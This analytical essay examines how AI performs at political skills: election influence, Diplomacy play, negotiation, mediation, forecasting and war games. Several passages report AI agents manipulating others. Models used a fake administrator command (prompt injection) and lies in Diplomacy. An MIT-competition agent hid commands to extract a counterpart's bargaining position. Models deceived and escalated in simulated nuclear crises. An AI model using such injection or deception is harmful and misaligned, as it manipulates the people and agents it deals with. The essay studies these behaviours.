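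Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots had no information about his race. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that chatbots would find them. A cybersecurity firm also found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers, meant to get chatbots to describe certain candidates for Congress favorably.

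It is unclear whether any of this changes votes. General-purpose chatbots are not instructed to support a candidate, and answers that favour different candidates may cancel out. Factual mistakes may be a bigger problem. Hindustan Times reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked the main chatbots for simple facts about the midterms and found that more than a quarter of the answers were false, out of date or incomplete.

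People who talk to the same chatbot for months may also come to trust it more than a stranger. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies at the UK AI Security Institute in which people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People grew most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking AI. These studies show that repeated contact can create a bond, but attachment is not the same as political influence, so they support the worry only indirectly.

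### Votes and turnout

David Rand, a senior author on the election experiments, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Ballots are secret, so researchers can rarely check whom someone voted for, but American public records show whether they voted.

Tech for Campaigns used such records to study texts that people sent for 25 Democratic candidates in 2018. Voters who received texts were 1% more likely to vote than those who did not, according to BuzzFeed News' *All Those Texts You Receive From Political Campaigns Actually Work*. The group ran the texting itself, and the result is only a correlation, since campaigns may have texted people who were already more likely to vote. People who replied were nearly 10% more likely to vote than people who didn't, but they were probably more interested in politics to begin with.

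Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which voters on a campaign's list receive AI texts, which receive texts written by people and which receive none, then looking up who voted. They would have to count everyone in each group, including those who never replied, because comparing only the people who talked to the AI would bring back the same bias. With turnout near 50%, about 19,000 voters per group would give a margin of error of one percentage point. Vector Political alone sent enough texts for a test of that size, but detecting an effect on turnout of a tenth of a point would require nearly 2 million voters per group.

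## Negotiation, diplomacy games and mediation

A politician who negotiates a budget or a treaty has to make concessions, unlike the persuaders in the experiments against champion debaters. The two sides share some interests but conflict on others. Either can walk away, and often no court can enforce their promises. Even a very good argument therefore achieves little if nobody is willing to sign the agreement. Researchers have tested parts of negotiating skill with a board game, bargaining exercises and group discussions.

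### How Cicero joined planning and dialogue

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers just before the First World War. Seven players compete for regions called supply centres, and whoever controls a majority of them wins. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, then all submit their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so players need allies, but they don't have to keep their promises.

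Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves. This works when one player's gain is the other's loss, because with enough computation the program finds a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In a game with allies, it may learn conventions that people don't share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that a program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly with several human players.

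Meta's Cicero combined a planning program with a small language model trained on messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. Cicero first predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chose its best move in response. It then formed an "intent", a set of moves for itself and for the player it was writing to. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent. Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero updated its intents whenever it sent or received a message.

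The predictions combined what people usually do with what would benefit them. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would make the move after this conversation, Q(a) is the move's value to that player, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and players who promise this keep their word 80% of the time. If attacking is worth one unit more to England than withdrawing, the predicted chance of an attack is 40% when λ is 1 and 93% when λ is 0.25. Cicero could therefore take a promise seriously without relying on it, and it never had to decide whether a message was a lie.

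Cicero's messages were largely honest, because the intent normally contained the move Cicero planned to make. For the other player's part of the intent, Cicero picked the move that helped it most from those the player might plausibly make.

### Cicero's results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The other players were not told that an AI was in their game, and none sent a message during play suggesting that they had noticed.

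Placing in the top 10% of an online league is strong play, but it is well short of the level of the world's best players. The games also allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably suits a program that can plan and write quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero considered only how messages would affect the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

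### Strategy or persuasion?

A player can win at Diplomacy through good moves or good negotiation, and the score does not separate the two. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested how much the messages contributed. In 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and three of them could send messages. Depending on the game, these were ordinary Cicero messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

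Copies of Cicero were poor partners for this test because they seldom changed their plans at another copy's suggestion. A person would probably be much less willing to cooperate with a player who sent random messages.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

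To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and recorded Cicero's plans. An attempt counted as a success if the other player made a suggested move they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. About 8% of messages were attempts, which implies roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 by Cicero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

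Distrust may explain part of the gap. These players knew that they were facing a computer, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. They also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for human messages, although software that checked messages against moves found that Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. (The software was unreliable, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real.)

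Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won mainly through strategy. The evidence supports this, even though Cicero might have persuaded more people if it had passed as human. An AI that negotiated openly for a government would face the same distrust of AI, so overcoming that distrust would be part of the skill.

### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

Meta designed Cicero specifically for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and Kimi-K2 came close with 40.6, while the smallest models scored about 30. The score combines years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. About 25 points apparently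 came from surviving to the end in 1925, so the better models conquered much more territory than the weaker ones.

None of these games included people, and the opponents were weak. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the tested models' orders. When the researchers told Devstral-Small in strong terms to attack more, it won nine of ten games as France instead of three. A model's score in Diplomacy may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on its ability.

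Two instances of GPT-4o also checked whether four of the models kept their promises. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. All four broke promises to support or join an attack much more often than promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see an emerging understanding of strategic cost in this pattern. A simpler explanation is that a neutral player keeps its promise by doing nothing, whereas supporting an attack requires a correct order, and the models often got orders wrong.

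In a separate experiment, models playing an isolated Turkey tried to improve relations with their enemies, all played by a small Mistral model. Lies worked 11% of the time, and appeals to reason rarely worked. The most successful method, which worked 31% of the time, was a fake administrator's command telling the other model to obey. This method exploits a weakness in the model being persuaded that human diplomats would not share.

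*DipLLM* (2025) reports that a specially trained language model averaged a score of 23.0% in Diplomacy games without messages, against opponents that included Cicero with its search switched off. That is well above an equal share, but it measures only strategy. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would play.

### Scoring a negotiation

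Negotiation researchers usually give each side a private table of points. Suppose a landlord and a tenant have to agree on the rent and the move-in date. The landlord cares more about the rent and the tenant more about the date.

| Outcome | Landlord's points | Tenant's points |
|---|---|---|
| High rent | 60 | 0 |
| Low rent | 0 | 40 |
| Early date | 0 | 60 |
| Late date | 40 | 0 |

If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 points. If they trade, with a high rent and an early date, each gets 60. The trade raises the total, which researchers call the value created, from 100 to 120. The value claimed is one side's share. A negotiator can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by winning most of a small total.

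The rate of agreement matters too. Suppose that either side gets 30 points elsewhere if the talks fail. A tough landlord who demands a high rent and a date halfway between early and late gets 80 points and leaves the tenant with 30, no better than walking away. If half of all tenants refuse, the tough landlord averages

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55

points. A friendlier landlord who offers the 60–60 trade and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 57. Researchers who looked only at completed deals would rank the tough landlord far ahead.

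Finally, a questionnaire can measure how satisfied the other side was. Satisfaction doesn't immediately affect the points, but a dissatisfied partner may refuse to negotiate again.

### The MIT competition

In a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions from 253 participants. According to MIT Sloan, the results were later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and covered more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions and could not show which model negotiates best.

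The agents behaved much like the two landlords. Those instructed to be warm and friendly claimed less value per deal, but they reached deals more often and earned more points overall in the negotiations with several issues. Agents instructed to be dominant claimed more value per deal.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It ranked in the lowest 4% for its partners' satisfaction, which kept it from winning overall. The best all-round agent reasoned at length before negotiating about its own goals, the other side's likely priorities and when to walk away. Its instructions protected the resulting plan from extraction. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its partners'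 satisfaction.

These percentiles compare agents with other agents. By March 2025, 259 people had also negotiated with the agents, 1,550 times in total, but the researchers considered this too few for a reliable ranking. People's satisfaction ratings correlated with those of AI partners at 0.54, which means that AI ratings account for less than a third of the variation in human ones. An agent that other agents rate highly may therefore still get low ratings from people.

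In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people, several leading language models and specially designed statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most, with aggressive offers that others often rejected, while people and language models achieved similar results overall. The published summary does not describe the people as professional negotiators, so matching them would not show that language models can match a trade negotiator or a diplomat, who would also normally have weeks to study the other side.

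### The Habermas Machine

A mediator takes no side and looks for wording that people who disagree can all accept. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could debate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom for their paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

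Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted 16 group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and sent the winning statement to the group. Members criticised the statement in writing, and the system repeated the process with their comments. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time.

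To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' statements 44%. If the five remaining members of a group chose independently at these rates, a majority would prefer the machine's statement about 61% of the time.

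The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human-written ones, and people tended to favour longer statements. But they still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising fairly or including the minority's view.

This is good evidence that the system beat ordinary people with some training at one written task. It does not show expert-level mediation, because professional mediators have far more practice and normally talk to the parties. Tessler and colleagues consider speed and scale more important than any superhuman ability. The system took seconds to do what took people several minutes, and in principle it could handle hundreds of opinions at once.

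Mediation also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But an exploratory analysis found a similar effect in the rounds that the human mediators won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

The researchers repeated the test in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, and agreement rose again. For instance, support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%. Participants did not hear expert testimony, as they usually would in a real assembly. The machine also does not check facts, so it can write a clear consensus statement based on a mistake the participants share.

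Critics have focused on what written mediation leaves out. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues concede that their method loses body language and participants' chance to get to know each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, relatively few empirical studies have measured how well such tools perform.

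Another limitation is that participants gave up nothing by agreeing. Someone can endorse a balanced paragraph about taxes without paying more tax, but the parties to a budget agreement have to accept real losses.

### Reputation, authority and voters

The tests also leave out most of the time over which political relationships develop. Suppose that breaking a promise gains a politician three points today but costs one point at every later meeting, because the other side stops cooperating. If the chance of another meeting is always w, the expected number of later meetings is w/(1 − w), and breaking the promise pays whenever

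w/(1 − w) < 3

or when w is below 75%. In a single negotiation w is zero, so betrayal always pays. The MIT agents met only once per exercise, and Cicero's league hid players' names, which kept reputations from carrying over between games. A system that did well under these conditions could be a disastrous foreign minister, and one that scored badly because it kept its word might be a good one.

The negotiators in these exercises could also commit their side just by saying yes. A minister usually needs approval from a cabinet, a party and perhaps a parliament. If each independently approves a deal 80% of the time, only about half of deals will pass all three. A good negotiator therefore leaves the other side with terms it can defend at home, even if that means scoring fewer points, but none of these tests rewards doing so.

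The researchers also supplied the points, so the landlord knew exactly how much a late date was worth. A politician has no such scores for deciding how many jobs in one region would justify higher prices for everyone else. Voters disagree about such questions, and they may punish a politician at the next election for answering wrongly.

An AI has no legal authority to sign a treaty, but this does not count against its negotiating ability, because it could prepare an excellent deal for a person to sign. Politicians, however, have to win their authority by getting elected and then holding together allies who could desert them, and this is a large part of the best politicians' skill.

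## Political forecasting and crisis decisions

Politicians constantly have to judge whether a coalition will hold or a rival is bluffing. Forecasting contests test this part of their work with questions about future events, such as next month's election. Unlike the answers to ordinary exams, the answers to these questions cannot have leaked into a model's training data, because the events have not happened yet.

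### A worked Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government loses a confidence vote | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Parliament ratifies a treaty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
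| The president vetoes the budget | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.18** |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events but has the worse score, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the president had signed the budget, the bold forecaster would have had the better score, 0.02 against 0.11. A single event can therefore reverse the ranking when there are only a few questions.

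### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions that are still unresolved when the forecasters answer. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

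The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 have answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on their market questions and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Only 57 of those market questions have resolved.

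In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. By July a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first to pass the median superforecaster on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference like the one observed would be common (p = 0.41). The Forecasting Research Institute calls this parity, but it does not prove that the two are equal, because a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few human forecasts.

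Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The superforecasters who made them worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts have done better than individuals in randomised trials. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

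### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline. This price is already a good forecast, and some models do little more than repeat it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as finding a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

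Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the price every time. The benchmark converts Brier scores to a Brier Index,

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

so that perfect foresight scores 100 and constant answers of 50% score 50. In August 2026 pure copying would have scored 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it unchanged.

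The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison with Cassi's system is fair in this respect. But a high market score mostly reflects what a crowd of other forecasters already knew. Cassi's adjusted score of −0.022 put it ahead of the superforecasters by about 0.005, less than a third of their own lead over the market.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup lasts four months and has about fifty questions, on subjects from elections to oil prices. Hundreds entered, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

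Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. This could be because expensive additions to a language model matter less than the start-ups hope, because he was lucky, or both.

Luck could easily decide such a contest. When Metaculus ranked professional forecasters and AI systems together in spring 2026, the average scores in first and tenth place were only about five points apart after 99 questions, and each of the top ten scores had a margin of error of six to eight points either way. With fifty questions, the margins would be about eight to eleven points. Astral Codex Ten reports that an AI system from the start-up Preseen did well in the spring Cup but was in 40th place partway through the summer.

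Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one winner, although systems built on the same few language models may do well or badly together by chance. Liang's system was also leading a separate AI-only contest, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The Cup rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can update its answers day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

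### Professional forecasters against the best bots

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems cannot copy them. It then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

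The AI team scored −20.0 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about ±6 points, so either team could be slightly better, but it is now very unlikely that the professionals lead by as much as they did in 2025.

Individual professionals did better against the AI systems than their team's tiny lead suggests. Four of the ten beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts seems to help the AI systems more than the professionals, perhaps because different systems make different mistakes, but only if the systems are good. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.1.

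### Politics and economic data

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus breaks its main comparison down by subject, so the evidence on politics alone is indirect. ForecastBench's two question types offer a rough substitute. Dataset questions have long records from which a program can calculate how often something happens, while market questions more often concern a single event, such as a vote. In April 2026, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, but AI was already close to them on dataset questions. AI reached parity on dataset questions first and on market questions a few months later.

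Dataset and market questions do not divide neatly by subject. Dataset questions include armed conflict, and Good Judgment notes that one market question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Metaculus' spring results show a similar pattern to ForecastBench's. The AI team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. There were only 21 numerical questions, so this could be chance.

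The evidence from finance is mixed. Astral Codex Ten judged in July that, if forced to choose, AI systems were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better in everything else. However, according to Good Judgment, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on US Federal Reserve decisions only matched the market. The system had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on the September 2025 decision by keeping their forecast of a rate cut at 100%. One such success is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who puts 100% on the correct outcome gets a perfect score.

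Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, may offer a more direct political comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI systems with those of the group's experts on six political events, but it gives no accuracy scores. One system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so the experts may have had more information.

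### Whether the prediction about human limits has failed

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting has held so far. Metaculus' professionals were still level with the best AI systems in the summer, and Cassi's small lead on ForecastBench could easily be due to chance. The Cup is the best evidence against the prediction, but some of its human entrants were not trained forecasters and some of its questions were not geopolitical.

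Nobody has yet tested the strongest version of the prediction, which concerns teams of trained people. The Metaculus professional team's forecast is an average of ten separate forecasts, and ForecastBench's superforecasters worked mostly alone. A proper test would let a team discuss and update its forecasts on geopolitical questions while the best AI systems did the same.

The recent trend is consistent with both views. If human forecasters are close to the limit, AI should catch up quickly and then level off, and the change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer fits that pattern. But the change is far too small to measure reliably, so random variation could be masking steady improvement. The contests also cover only a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting over periods of years, though Hindustan Times notes that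 good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

### From forecasts to choices

A minister deciding whether to mobilise troops needs a conditional forecast, which estimates how the choice would change the risk of war. In November 2026, AI still trailed the best human forecasters at conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten.

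Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that half of all crises are severe, with a 40% chance of war, and half are mild, with a 5% chance, and that mobilising makes no difference to either. Leaders mobilise in 80% of severe crises and 20% of mild ones. The chance of war after mobilisation is then

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

and without mobilisation it is 12%. A forecaster who gives exactly these figures is right, but a minister who stays at home because of them gains nothing. Mobilisation is a sign of a severe crisis here, not a cause of war. Forecasting contests cannot easily score the causal question, because only one of the two choices ever happens.

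### Language models in war games

Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises to see what they choose. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), teams drawn from more than 200 national security experts played a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The researchers also had language models play the roles of the same teams.

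The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. A model's aggressiveness and the number of actions it chose also depended on whether it first wrote out a discussion between the players or simply stated the team's decision. The simulated players hardly reacted to one another in these discussions, and their backgrounds and preferences did not affect the results as they should have. The models are now long out of date, but their sensitivity to how the simulation was run is still a reason for caution with newer experiments.

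In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of opposing sides in nuclear crises. They tried to deceive each other by signalling intentions they did not mean to act on, and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

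These results show that the models can reason strategically, but it is less clear how they would behave in a real crisis. A model may escalate more readily when it thinks it is playing a game where nobody dies. Its behavior also depends on its instructions. In the Diplomacy games, a strongly worded order to attack turned a losing model into a winning one. No people played Payne's crises under the same conditions, so there is no human baseline. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

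Neither study shows who made better decisions. The comparison with experts measures only how similar the choices were, and a model that differed from the experts might have been wiser or more reckless. None of the choices had real consequences by which to judge them. In Payne's simulations, a model could win by taking a risk that no sane government would accept.

Real outcomes would not settle the matter quickly either, since a good decision can end badly. Suppose one adviser's decisions lead to war in 10% of crises and another's in 5%. Researchers would need over 400 comparable crises for each adviser to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and there have not been that many.

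### What an accurate forecaster still lacks

Someone has to decide which forecasts are worth making. In Good Judgment's trials, language models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that made a question useful. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and writing a question is easier than knowing what a country should want.

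Probabilities alone do not determine which goals are worth pursuing. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He still supports the campaign for such a treaty, which can be reasonable even if both forecasts are right. If the campaign raises the chance from 1% to 3%, it will still probably fail, but the extra two percentage points may be worth the effort to someone who values the treaty highly enough.

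The example also shows that politicians can act on a forecast to change the outcome, which contestants are not supposed to do. A party leader who hears that a coalition has a 70% chance of collapse may save it by offering its partners a concession. The forecast then scores badly, although it was useful and may have been correct when it was made. How others respond to a decision can also depend on who makes it. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people then have less control over whether to carry them out.

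Finally, the Brier score gives every question the same weight. The Straits Times mentions forecasts about the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and a Shakira song's chart performance, and an equally large error on either affects a contestant's score equally. A head of government has to decide how much a 5% risk of war matters compared with a 60% risk of losing a vote, then defend that decision to the people who bear the consequences and can remove the government from office.
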